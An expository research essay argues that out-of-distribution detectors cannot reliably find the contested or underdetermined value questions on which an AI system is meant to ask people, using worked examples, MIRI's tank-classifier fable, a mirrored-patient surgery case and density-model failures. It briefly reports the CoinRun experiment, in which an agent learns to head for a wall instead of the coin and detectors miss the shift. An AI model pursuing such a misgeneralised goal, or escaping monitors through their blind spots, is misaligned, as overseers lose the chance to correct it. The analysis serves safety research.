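# Out-of-distribution detectors as a substitute for detecting value ambiguity

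## Novelty detectors, value ambiguity and the proposal to link them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a field of machine learning that studies how to recognize inputs unlike a model's training examples. A detector usually runs alongside the model and flags such inputs so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Some AI safety researchers have hoped to use these existing detectors to find decisions that depend on an unresolved question of value, where they want an AI system to stop and consult people. How well this would work depends on how often unfamiliar inputs and unresolved value questions occur together.

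### Training distributions and inputs from outside them

A model learns from a finite set of examples. Statisticians treat these examples as draws from a source that produces some inputs often, some rarely and some never. The probabilities of those inputs make up the training distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of food. Its training distribution doesn't include selfies, so if a user uploads one, it is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. An ordinary classifier can't decline the selfie and has to assign it to one of its food categories, possibly with high confidence.

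The literature distinguishes two ways in which inputs can differ from the training data. Covariate shift, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it, is a change in the distribution of the input X while the distribution of the correct label Y given X stays the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention the change from handwritten to typed characters and from photographs to cartoons, where a cartoon cat should still be labelled a cat. Semantic shift introduces a new kind of thing for which none of the model's labels is correct, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier whose only labels are cat and dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and illustrates them with driving. Night is a covariate shift because the road users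 are familiar but the light is poor, while a bicycle is a semantic shift, day or night, for a system that wasn't trained to recognise bicycles.

Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift. Yang and colleagues point out that under covariate shift, engineers normally want the model to keep giving correct answers, except in settings such as medical imaging, where a model should refuse any input that differs from its training data. So even within the field, an unfamiliar input is not always a reason to stop. Yang and colleagues also bring several overlapping names for the subject (anomaly detection, open set recognition, outlier detection) into one framework. Here, "novelty detector" means any score and threshold that flag inputs as unlike the training data.

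Out-of-distribution detection has long been linked to handing control to a human. The stock example is a self-driving car that encounters an unusual scene, warns the driver and gives up control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that consults an expert driver when the model's uncertainty is high. In these cases everyone agrees that the goal is to avoid a crash, and the human supplies competence that the machine lacks.

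### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A novelty detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and flags the input when the score is greater than a threshold t. The score can be based on the probability that a model of the training data assigns around the input (density), a classifier's confidence in its top class (softmax confidence), a quantity computed from the classifier's raw outputs (energy), or the distance between the input's internal representation and those of the training examples (feature distance). Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the cases sought but also produces more false alarms.

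Suppose an AI assistant faces 10,000 choices, of which 100 raise an open value question. A detector flags 80 of those 100 and 990 of the other 9,900. Its recall, the share of open value questions that it flags, is 80/100, or 80 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of the other choices that it flags, is 990/9,900, or 10 per cent. But its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 80/1,070, or about 7.5 per cent, so the people on call would answer more than a dozen questions for each one that mattered. If half of the 10,000 choices had raised an open question, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 89 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all choices classified correctly, is misleading here because a detector that never flags anything would score 99 per cent on the original 10,000.

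To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe it as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They offer a rough grading, which they call debatable, in which anything above 0.9 is excellent and anything below 0.6 fails. They also warn that AUROC is not ideal when positives are much rarer or much more common than negatives, so they report a second measure based on precision. Researchers also commonly report the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95 per cent.

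All of these measures depend on what counts as a positive case. In a typical benchmark, the training data are small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and the positives are images of house numbers (SVHN). An AUROC of 0.95 on that test would mean the score separates house numbers from animals and vehicles very well. For a system that should ask about values, the positives are choices that raise an open value question, so the detector would need to be tested again on a list of such choices.

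### Contested, underdetermined and settled choices

Value ambiguity occurs when the value of a choice is contested or underdetermined. These conditions have different causes, and a choice can meet both.

A choice is *contested* when people who understand it disagree about it. Whether to serve meat at a wedding is a contested choice for many families. The guests know what meat is and where it comes from, and they have faced the question many times, but they still disagree.

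A choice is *underdetermined* when past judgments can be extended to it in two or more incompatible ways. For example, an owner tells a house-sitter to throw out old newspapers and keep family letters. The house-sitter then finds an old newspaper with a letter from the owner's grandmother written in its margins. Both instructions apply, and nothing the owner has said indicates which takes priority.

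A choice is *settled* if it is neither contested nor underdetermined. For example, if a passer-by sees a stranger drop a wallet and the stranger is still in sight, whether to give it back is a settled choice.

Asking for help can settle an underdetermined case, because the case is underdetermined only relative to a body of past judgments, and another judgment can be added. The house-sitter, for example, can phone the owner and get an answer. Asking may not settle a contested case, because a group of people can still disagree however many judgments are collected. Phoning one wedding guest gives one guest's opinion, and phoning the rest only shows how the guests disagree. The proposal to have AI systems notice ambiguity and ask about it was developed almost entirely around underdetermined cases.

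### The tank classifier and the search for rival generalisations

The proposal took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on long-term AI safety. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein named the problem "inductive ambiguity identification" in a 2014 research agenda. The best-known illustration is the tank classifier, which Yudkowsky (2015) introduces as an old machine learning fable in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the explanatory wiki Arbital. Someone trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in a forest, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network learns to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

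The tank story is probably a fable, since its details vary between versions. In Soares's version, the tanks are under cloud and the empty woods are in sunshine. In the version in MIRI's 2016 agenda, Soviet tanks are in the sun and American tanks are under cloud. But that agenda also reports a similar story from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich about his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to identify bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. Staff had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in them.

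Yudkowsky was interested in how the labels fit several simple concepts at once. The user could have meant "camouflaged tanks", "sunny days" or "bright pixels", and a learner that prefers simple rules will settle on "bright pixels", which is by far the simplest. He wanted an algorithm that would detect when more than one fairly simple boundary separates the data, and then ask the user which one was intended. He distinguished this from the ordinary practice of querying a human about borderline cases. A learner that had already settled on brightness would show the user random fields of pixels at middling brightness, which the user would label "not tanks". The learner would then have a very exact threshold for the wrong concept, without ever having asked about the others.

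*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) applies the story to values. Suppose a training set gives high ratings to real happy people and low ratings to real suffering. The rule "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable" fits every example, because the set includes no dolls with low ratings, and a powerful system that adopted this rule might fill the world with smiling animatronic dolls. Soares concludes that a safe learner would have to find the dimensions on which its training data provide no information and ask its operators about them. But such a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and only ask whether brains are necessary long after the operators had lost interest. The training data provide no information about wind either, so gaps in the data are easy to find, but it is hard to pick out the ones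 people would care about.

The research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed inductive ambiguity first among its eight topics. It defined the task as training systems to detect cases whose classification is highly under-determined by the training data, and to query the user only when necessary. On the tank data, the classifier should recognise that it has no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for clarification. Jessica Taylor gave another example in a talk that year, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). A classifier has seen only house cats and dogs, and then receives a picture of a wild cat. People know that wild cats are cats, but the training labels do not settle whether they belong in that class, so ideally the classifier would output "This is ambiguous".

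In the same talk, Taylor outlined a formal learning game in which the true answer for each image is the probability that a human would label it a cat. If human labellers split evenly on an image, the true answer is one half, and a learner that outputs one half has nothing to flag. Ambiguity in this sense is uncertainty about which rule is right, so a choice can be contested without being ambiguous. For example, people may be divided over meat at weddings, and a model can predict precisely how divided they are.

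### How unfamiliarity took the place of ambiguity

The 2016 agenda merges the two aims in a short passage on related work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had just listed distributional shift among several practical safety problems. One remedy was to detect novelty and then do something cautious, such as query a human. Taylor and colleagues wrote that their framing differed only slightly and that the underlying technical challenge was the same.

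There is a reasonable argument for treating novelty and value ambiguity as the same, because two rules that both fit every training example can disagree only about inputs outside the training set. The tank classifier's mistake would show up on a photograph of a tank under cloud or an empty forest in sunshine, and the training set contains neither. An alarm that went off for everything outside the training set would therefore catch every case of this kind, but it would also go off for new inputs on which all the rival rules agree. No working detector is that sensitive, since it would flag every new photograph. Detectors instead flag inputs based on a score, and a tank under cloud may well score as ordinary when the training data contain many tanks and many clouds. The argument also doesn't cover contested choices, where the disagreement can lie in the training examples themselves.

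OOD detectors were also more convenient. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that methods that compared rival rules directly had good guarantees only for very simple families of rules, and modern neural networks are far more complex. OOD detection was about to grow quickly. Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017 and describe a large number of methods since then, many of which an engineer can add to a trained network without retraining it.

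Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, switched the terms "open-category classification" and "inductive ambiguity detection" between two versions of a post that describe the same method. The first version, *Ambiguity Detection* (March 2018), opens with the problem of designing classifiers that reliably output "I don't know" for inputs well outside their training set. This problem is open-category classification, also called open set recognition. Turner called inductive ambiguity detection "a closely-related problem" and wrote that a general solution to open-category classification could allow for agents that know when to ask for clarification. In the updated version, he changed the title to *Open-Category Classification* and replaced open-category classification with inductive ambiguity detection in the sentence about asking for clarification.

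Turner proposed training a classifier on a loss that penalizes the share of the input space assigned to known classes, along with errors and complexity. The classifier would then draw each class as tightly around its examples as the complexity penalty allowed and label the rest of the space "unknown". This develops the first item on Yudkowsky's list of possible approaches, a narrower boundary around the training data. The method might succeed on the tank photographs, since a tank under cloud could fall outside both regions. But the classifier would give the same "unknown" label to a photograph of a bus, and the label wouldn't show that the tank photograph was ambiguous between two concepts or what to ask a person. Turner suggested testing the proposal first on very small input spaces.

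Benjamin Plaut of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley gives the most recent full statement of the plan in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He argues that many safety failures are failures to generalise correctly under distribution shift, and that such shift brings uncertainty which no reward function can settle in advance. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface that only ever held mugs and ingredients. In deployment, there is a vase on the surface. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. Plaut wants agents to recognise when they are out of distribution or uncertain, then ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives. He argues that asking only when needed might let one person supervise many agents.

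The vase is a clear case of underdetermination because past experience extends to it in three incompatible ways. It is also a new object on the table, so the example cannot show whether a detector would respond to the underdetermination or to the novelty. Plaut's phrase "out-of-distribution or uncertain" covers either.

One of Plaut's own experiments shows that OOD detectors can miss value ambiguity. He and his collaborators used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is meant to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" fit the training data equally well. When the coin was then moved, sophisticated OOD detectors were ineffective at identifying the change, according to the condensed version of *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, posted in February 2026. They did worse than a crude rule that the agent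 should probably ask for help if it has been on a level for a while without solving it. The experiment didn't test human values directly, and Plaut notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this kind of failure outside video games. He calls designing detectors for such subtle shifts a major open problem.

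## Why a new input need not raise an open value question

Plaut's vase is both new and underdetermined, but novelty and value ambiguity depend on different things. For contested choices, the argument has three premises:

1. Whether an input is novel depends on how often inputs like it occur. This is a fact about p(x), the distribution of inputs.
2. Whether a choice is contested depends on how people judge it. This is a fact about p(judgment | x), the distribution of people's judgments given the input.
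3. Either distribution can change while the other stays fixed.

It follows that no function of p(x) alone can detect contested choices, unless some further assumption links the two distributions.

The third premise holds because the joint distribution of inputs and judgments is the product p(x) × p(judgment | x), and any p(x) can be combined with any p(judgment | x). Either factor can also change alone in practice. Covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs, while the judgments alone change when a family starts to argue about a Christmas custom that it still keeps as often as before.

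### Two towns with the same requests

Suppose two towns, Ashby and Barton, each use an AI system to handle requests about the local park. The two systems receive the same requests equally often, but the towns' residents have different opinions.

| Request | Share of requests (both towns) | Residents in favour, Ashby | Residents in favour, Barton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mow the football pitch | 60% | 98% | 98% |
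| Let dogs off the lead | 39% | 52% | 97% |
| Hold a firework display | 1% | 97% | 52% |

People disagree about dogs in Ashby and about fireworks in Barton. A novelty detector computes its score from the requests, so it gives the same output in both towns. If it flags firework displays because they are rare, it is right in Barton. In Ashby, it triggers a question about a display that nearly everyone wants, and it allows dogs off the lead without triggering one. A detector that flagged dogs and ignored fireworks would be right only in Ashby.

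A more sophisticated detector would not help, because the same training data would produce the same detector in both towns. This holds even for a large neural network trained on the full wording of every request. If a request is contested in only one town, the detector's answer is correct in exactly one of them. A detector that flags such a request at random, with probability q, is right with probability q in the town where the request is contested and 1 − q in the other, so its average accuracy is 50%.

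A type of request can also become more or less common while people's opinions about it stay the same. If it rains in Ashby for a month, requests about dogs become rare and their novelty score rises, but the residents are as divided over them as before.

The same reasoning applies to underdetermined choices if past judgments replace votes. Suppose the house-sitter also works for a second owner, who has identical possessions but says to keep anything with family handwriting on it. Whether to keep the newspaper with the grandmother's letter is underdetermined in the first house but settled in the second.

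This argument might seem open to an objection that was raised against a similar one on the forum LessWrong. The post *implications of automated ontology identification* discusses learning human concepts from a limited set of easy examples. A commenter on it imagined two settings with the same labelled examples but different right answers for some new case, and concluded that a safe system could never say yes to that case. A reply defending the post objected that this reasoning would also make statistical learning impossible. Someone who trains a classifier on cats and dogs could always have meant some other question that fits the same labels, but in practice they didn't.

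The reply is right that learning needs an assumption to connect old examples to new cases. Engineers can test the assumption behind a cat and dog classifier by checking the classifier on labelled photographs it hasn't seen. A novelty detector for the park relies on the assumption that rare requests tend to be the contested ones. This may be true in some towns, but it can only be tested by asking residents what they think.

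A detector that uses a second distribution of inputs still needs this assumption. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends likelihood ratios, which compare an input's probability under two distributions, as a principled way to detect novelty. If both distributions describe only requests, the ratio is the same in Ashby and Barton. The ratio q(x)/p(x) would find contested requests if p(x) were the distribution of all requests and q(x) the distribution of contested ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is contested would then be proportional to the ratio. But someone would first have to collect a representative set of contested requests.

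### New or familiar, settled or ambiguous

Novelty and value ambiguity can occur in any combination.

| | Settled | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Returning a dropped wallet to its owner | Serving meat at a wedding |
| **New** | Buying a brand of bin bags that came out this week | Throwing out the newspaper with the grandmother's letter in its margins |

A perfect novelty detector would flag everything in the bottom row and nothing in the top row. If it were used to detect value ambiguity, its precision would be P(ambiguous | new), the share of new choices that are ambiguous. Its recall would be P(new | ambiguous), the share of ambiguous choices that are new. Both numbers depend only on the choices the system faces, so engineers can't raise them by recognising novelty more accurately.

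Here are two invented sets of 10,000 choices. The first could come from a household assistant that often deals with new products and old family disagreements. The second could come from a system that approves purchases for an office where staff agree about ordinary business and the rules don't cover most new cases.

| | Household | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and settled | 9,000 | 9,400 |
| Familiar and contested | 500 | 100 |
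| New and settled | 450 | 100 |
| New and ambiguous | 50 | 400 |
| Precision of a perfect novelty detector | 50/500 = 10% | 400/500 = 80% |
| Recall of a perfect novelty detector | 50/550 = 9.1% | 400/500 = 80% |

In the household, the detector triggers 500 questions, of which 450 are needless, and misses ten of every eleven ambiguous choices. Its AUROC is about 0.52, barely better than guessing. The detector is nearly useless even though new choices are almost twice as likely to be ambiguous as familiar ones (10 per cent compared with about 5.3 per cent).

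Lowering the threshold so that the detector also flags familiar choices doesn't help much. Suppose its scores for these choices are unrelated to whether people dispute them. To reach a recall of 80 per cent, it would have to flag 78 per cent of the familiar choices as well as all the new ones, and the assistant would interrupt the family over 7,910 of its 10,000 choices.

In the office, the same detector is a good proxy for value ambiguity, with an AUROC of about 0.89. It still misses 100 ambiguous choices, all of them familiar. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

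When a perfect novelty detector is used to find ambiguous choices, its precision multiplied by the share of choices that are new equals its recall multiplied by the share that are ambiguous, because both products equal the share that are both new and ambiguous. Precision can't exceed 1, so recall can't exceed the share of new choices divided by the share of ambiguous ones. If 5 per cent of choices are new and 20 per cent are ambiguous, the detector finds only a quarter of the ambiguous ones even if every new choice is ambiguous.

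A similar mismatch arises where nobody disagrees about values. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* discusses runtime monitors, which try to identify and discard a neural network's unsafe predictions before they do harm. It argues that engineers should evaluate a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, and that detecting inputs unlike the training data is a poor framework for designing one. A network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so familiarity and correctness form a four-cell table too. Likewise, engineers should evaluate a system that should ask about values by how well it identifies open value questions, rather than unfamiliar inputs.

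### Distance from precedent

The case for novelty detectors is stronger with underdetermined choices, because past judgments are usually a better guide to similar cases than to remote ones. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that a system could extrapolate from labelled examples, with less confidence the further a case was from them. A reply defending the post accepted this.

Suppose each option has a rating, positive if it is acceptable and negative if it isn't, and that ratings change by at most L per unit of distance between options. If people gave a past case the positive rating m, a new case at distance d must have a rating between m − Ld and m + Ld. This range is 2Ld wide, so uncertainty grows with distance. But the verdict is underdetermined only if the range includes both positive and negative ratings, which requires d to be greater than m/L.

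Suppose L is 1. A new case five units from a precedent rated 10 has a rating between 5 and 15, so it is clearly acceptable. A case two units from a precedent rated 1 has a rating between −1 and 3, so it could be acceptable or unacceptable. If these are the only precedents nearby, a detector that measures distance will flag the acceptable case before the doubtful one.

The distance at which a system should ask is therefore m/L, and both m and L describe judgments. L can also depend on the direction of the change. Changing the colour of a child's medicine hardly matters, but slightly increasing the dose can matter a great deal. Distance works as a proxy where most precedents are about equally clear and most changes matter about equally. The original argument allows for a linking assumption like this, which may hold in a narrow domain such as the office.

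Some cases are also underdetermined because they are close to several precedents. The grandmother's newspaper resembles both the things to throw out and the things to keep. If it resembled neither, the house-sitter would have a different reason to ask.

Distance from precedent is even less useful for detecting contested choices. Ashby's residents have already voted on whether to allow dogs off the lead, so that question's distance from precedent is zero, but the residents are still divided.

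### Detectors that learn from labels

Many detectors use the outputs or internal features of a classifier, which learned from labels as well as inputs. These detectors therefore use more information than p(x), so the original argument doesn't cover them. How much this extra information helps depends on what the labels are.

The labels usually name kinds of object, so a classifier that learned to tell dogs from fireworks has no information about whether people approve of either. Li and colleagues argue that such detectors measure the wrong thing even when the aim is only to find novelty, because learning to separate known classes doesn't teach a classifier to recognise anything else. They say this problem has no simple fix.

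Labels that record verdicts would be more relevant, but they omit disagreement if each case has a single verdict. A majority in both Ashby and Barton supports all three requests, so if a classifier were trained on majority verdicts, every label would be "allow" in both towns. The training data would again be identical, and the two-town argument would apply to this detector too.

If the training data include individual votes, the classifier can learn that Ashby splits 52 to 48 over dogs. Its uncertainty about the next vote is then evidence of whether the choice is contested. But this evidence comes from the votes, and it would be just as strong for a request the town receives every morning. An engineer with such data can estimate disagreement directly, without using novelty as a proxy.

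### Novelty in the features that matter

Another way to defend novelty detectors is to change what they measure, since most new things are new in unimportant ways. A detector that measured novelty only in the features that bear on people's values would ignore new bin bags and flag new threats to someone's health or freedom.

The LessWrong post and its comments examine this idea. The post responds to a request from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, for feedback on its report about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting truthful answers from a powerful predictive model about situations that humans can't check. The post considers an automatic method that learns to answer a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from cases easy enough for humans to label. The method must never say yes when the true answer is no, and must say yes to at least one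 case outside the easy set.

The post argues that such a method could be applied repeatedly, because each correct new answer adds to the known cases it can learn from. If the method can always find another answer, it will eventually extend the concept to situations nobody has imagined. Otherwise it has to stop at the right point, and the post claims that this requires an understanding of human values. The post calls the argument semi-formal and says it could easily be wrong.

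#### The licensed and experienced pilots

The post illustrates the point with a paragliding event its narrator attended. The organisers had been sorting pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the legally required licence. They had several reasonable ways to adjust their categories and chose between them according to their goals.

One commenter thought a machine could handle this case. Every pilot in the training data was either both licensed and experienced or neither, so a system could detect this pattern and refuse to judge anyone who had only one of the two features. The commenter, who claimed no expertise in machine learning, suggested that this was what "out-of-distribution detection" meant.

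The commenter also pointed out that if the unlicensed beginners happened to be called John, Sarah and Kelly, the system would need some reason to treat licences and experience, rather than names, as the relevant features. The commenter hoped that some concepts are natural enough for a learner to prefer them.

The number of irrelevant combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the system records ten yes-or-no features of each pilot, including licence, experience and whether the helmet is blue, and that by coincidence all ten are yes for the qualified pilots and no for the beginners. The system has then seen two of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a detector that flags every unseen combination would flag the other 1,022. Licence and experience differ in 512 of these. In the remaining 510 they agree, so the pilot is an ordinary qualified pilot or beginner with,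 say, an unexpected helmet. If all the unseen combinations were equally common, about half of the system's questions would be needless. The share would be higher if blue helmets were more common than foreign experts.

A detector restricted to licence and experience would flag exactly the right 512. But someone has to choose those two features, and the choice depends on the organisers' goals. If they cared only about complying with the law, experience would be irrelevant and the foreign pilot would be a settled case.

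#### The mirrored diamond and the mirrored patient

A reply defending the post agreed that OOD detection was the right sort of tool, then gave a harder example. A system that guards a diamond should learn that the diamond can move or turn and still be in the vault. It should also accept a process that replaces the diamond with its mirror image, because this changes nothing people value in a diamond.

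Now suppose the system plans robotic surgery and has to predict whether the patient will be healthy. Again, small changes of position and orientation are harmless. But a plan that mirrored the patient's whole body would be fatal. Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirrored body would be incompatible with all the food on Earth, so the patient would starve. The reply concluded that a detector needs to identify inputs that are "out of distribution with respect to our values".

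Moving, turning and mirroring an object all preserve the distance between every pair of its atoms. An engineer who wants a detector to ignore position and orientation might therefore have it compare bodies by those distances, but then the mirrored patient would match the original exactly. The engineer could add a feature that changes sign under reflection, such as the signed volume of the tetrahedron formed by four chosen atoms. This feature could let the detector flag the mirrored patient as new, but it could also cause a false alarm over a mirrored diamond. In the earlier model, L is zero for reflecting a diamond and very large for reflecting a patient.

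According to the reply, a system might reasonably treat mirroring as out of distribution in both cases, but it probably would not learn to do so on its own. Developers could forbid all very sophisticated plans, but they would then fall behind less careful competitors. According to another reply, in a parallel exchange about a mirrored pet dog, developers could add a special rule against mirroring but would then face the same problem with some other transformation.

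The mirrored patient is an imperfect example of value ambiguity, however, because nobody who understood the consequences would want the operation. The problem is that the planner or the human supervisor may not know about the molecules, and according to the reply about the dog, an ordinary question about food would expose this. "Healthy" could mean having organs in good order or being able to go on living, but that ambiguity doesn't leave the decision open. The example does show that we can't judge the importance of a change from its size or geometry.

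#### Whether the proposal is circular

If a detector must measure novelty with respect to human values, its designers seem to need the knowledge it was supposed to make unnecessary. Let f(x) be the features that the detector uses from an input x. These features contain everything relevant only if people's judgments depend on x through f(x) alone, so that p(judgment | x) = p(judgment | f(x)). Checking that equation requires information about judgments, which the input distribution p(x) doesn't provide.

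A system might find the right features by learning to compress its data. A commenter under another forum post, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, proposed something like this. A factory robot would pass its sensor data through an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, and shut down if too much of the data failed to compress. If the robot opened an emergency exit while chasing a dropped part, the daylight and open sky would look nothing like the factory, so the robot would stop.

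A reply there doubted that "off-distribution" was quite the right concept. Suppose the factory installs a new machine with AI features, and the robot has never trained alongside another AI system. This could change the robot's behaviour in harmful ways, but the machine might look and act enough like the old equipment for an autoencoder to compress its data well. An autoencoder keeps the features that help it reconstruct sensor data. Daylight affects many pixels, but a machine's ability to make decisions might affect very few.

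So the circularity objection shows that a detector can't find the relevant features from inputs alone. It is weaker against a detector whose designers specify some of those features, because knowing which features matter is easier than knowing what to do about them. The paragliding organisers could have listed licence and experience in advance without deciding which should take priority if they conflicted. A detector with that list would have flagged the foreign pilot, and the organisers could then have decided the case themselves.

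Another commenter under the ontology post defended a limited form of learning from examples. The commenter argued that around any set of examples there is a larger set of cases that are "definitely not going too far", the simplest of which are logical consequences of the examples. A system could answer within that larger set and refuse elsewhere, without a full theory of human values. This seems right, but a logical consequence can look nothing like the examples it follows from. An unfamiliar case can therefore belong to the set, and the system would need some way to recognise that it does.

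A list of relevant features also misses any feature its writers don't know about. In the reply about the dog, the owner had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules, so wouldn't have listed handedness, and even an autopsy might have found every organ normal. A new combination of relevant features also need not be ambiguous. A licensed pilot with twice as many flying hours as anyone in the training data is new in a relevant feature, but the organisers would admit that pilot without question.

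Even a perfect list would leave the dispute over meat at the wedding undetected, because the families are already familiar with the meal, the animal's suffering, the couple's traditions and the guests' preferences.

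## Density detectors

Density detectors estimate p(x), the distribution of inputs, and flag any input where the estimate is low. They learn only from inputs, so the two-town argument fully applies to them. In practice, they have also had trouble with the easier task of recognising unfamiliar inputs.

### How a generative model produces a flag

A generative model learns to imitate its training data, and many also assign a probability density p(x) to any input x. Training adjusts the model to raise the average log p(x) over the training examples. The total probability is always 1, so raising the density around the examples lowers it elsewhere.

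One common design is the normalising flow, an invertible function f that converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x). Training makes the lists for familiar images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, in which every number independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term measures how dense the Gaussian is at z. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

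To turn densities into flags, an engineer picks a threshold and flags any input whose density falls below it. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes the usual rule, which sets the threshold so that, say, 95 per cent of the distribution has a density above it. For a single number that follows a standard Gaussian, the threshold is a density of about 0.058, and the detector flags anything more than 1.96 units from zero. But infinitely many other regions also contain 95 per cent of the distribution. For example, a detector that flagged only numbers within 0.063 of zero would flag familiar inputs just as often. An engineer who uses the usual rule is therefore assuming that anomalies lie where density is low.

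### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this assumption could fail badly for images. They trained a normalising flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it gave to other images, including the SVHN house numbers. They reported density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values in each image (3,072), so a lower figure means a higher density.

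| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 model | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| A uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

The house numbers scored 1.075 bits per dimension lower than the held-out photographs, or about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model gave them higher densities. A detector that flagged low densities would catch the random pixels, but it would flag most of the photographs before the house numbers.

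The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model and several other pairs of datasets. For instance, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. But the effect ran in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers correctly gave lower densities to the photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result using the mean and variance of the pixel values. Suppose a one-dimensional model has learned a standard Gaussian, so its log density is a constant minus x²/2. If new inputs also have mean 0 but have variance v, their average log density is the same constant minus v/2. Inputs with a variance of 0.5 therefore score higher than the training data, which has a variance of 1. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they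 score higher for the same reason. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their density, as the explanation predicts. The explanation relies on an approximation that Nalisnick and colleagues call crude, and they derived the result only for a simplified version of Glow.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reviews several other causes that later researchers have proposed, including that low-level features shared by most images dominate the density and that the models estimate the density badly. The problem may also be less serious outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) addresses its rarity in tabular data.

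### Density and typicality

Even with a correct density, the densest point can look nothing like a sample. In a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, each sample is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the density is highest at the origin, where all of them are zero. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, so it is usually close to 1,000, and the distance is usually close to √1,000, or about 31.6. About 99.7 per cent of samples lie at a distance between 29.5 and 33.7 from the origin.

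The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times the density at 31.6 units. But nearly all the samples fall at about that distance, because there is vastly more space there than near the origin.

A typicality test therefore flags an input when its log density is unusually high or low. If H is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, the test flags x when |−log p(x) − H| is greater than a tolerance ε. This test would flag the origin, and it could flag the house numbers because their density is too high.

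The test also misses some outliers. A point whose first coordinate is √1,000 and whose other 999 coordinates are zero passes because it has exactly the average log density, even though its first coordinate is almost 32 standard deviations from the mean.

Li and colleagues argue that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. One could measure the average of a sample's coordinates instead of its distance from the origin. That average is close to zero for nearly every sample, so the origin is typical by that measure.

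### How density depends on coordinates

Density also depends on how someone describes the inputs. Suppose the prices of an office's purchases, in hundreds of pounds, have the density e⁻ˣ. A £1 purchase (x = 0.01) has a density of 0.99, and a £100 purchase (x = 1) has a density of 0.37. If the office's software records the natural logarithm of each price instead, the density becomes xe⁻ˣ. The £100 purchase still has a density of 0.37, but the density of the £1 purchase falls to 0.0099. A detector that flags densities below 0.1 would now flag the £1 purchase, although the purchases are the same and either record can be converted exactly into the other.

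The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If f converts one description into another, the density of f(x) in the new description is

p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Where f spreads points apart the density falls, and where it pushes them together the density rises. Le Lan and Dinh use the formula to show how little a density by itself reveals:

- Under weak conditions, some invertible change of description makes the distribution uniform. Every input then has the same density, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell them apart.
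- For almost any continuous positive score, there is a description in which each input's density equals that score. The ranking of inputs can therefore be reversed or rearranged at will.
- In two or more dimensions, some changes of description swap the densities of two chosen points but leave the overall distribution exactly as it was.

These results hold even for a perfect density model, so more data or a larger network wouldn't remove the problem. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another example, in which a change of variables causes a search for low-density points to miss the anomalies.

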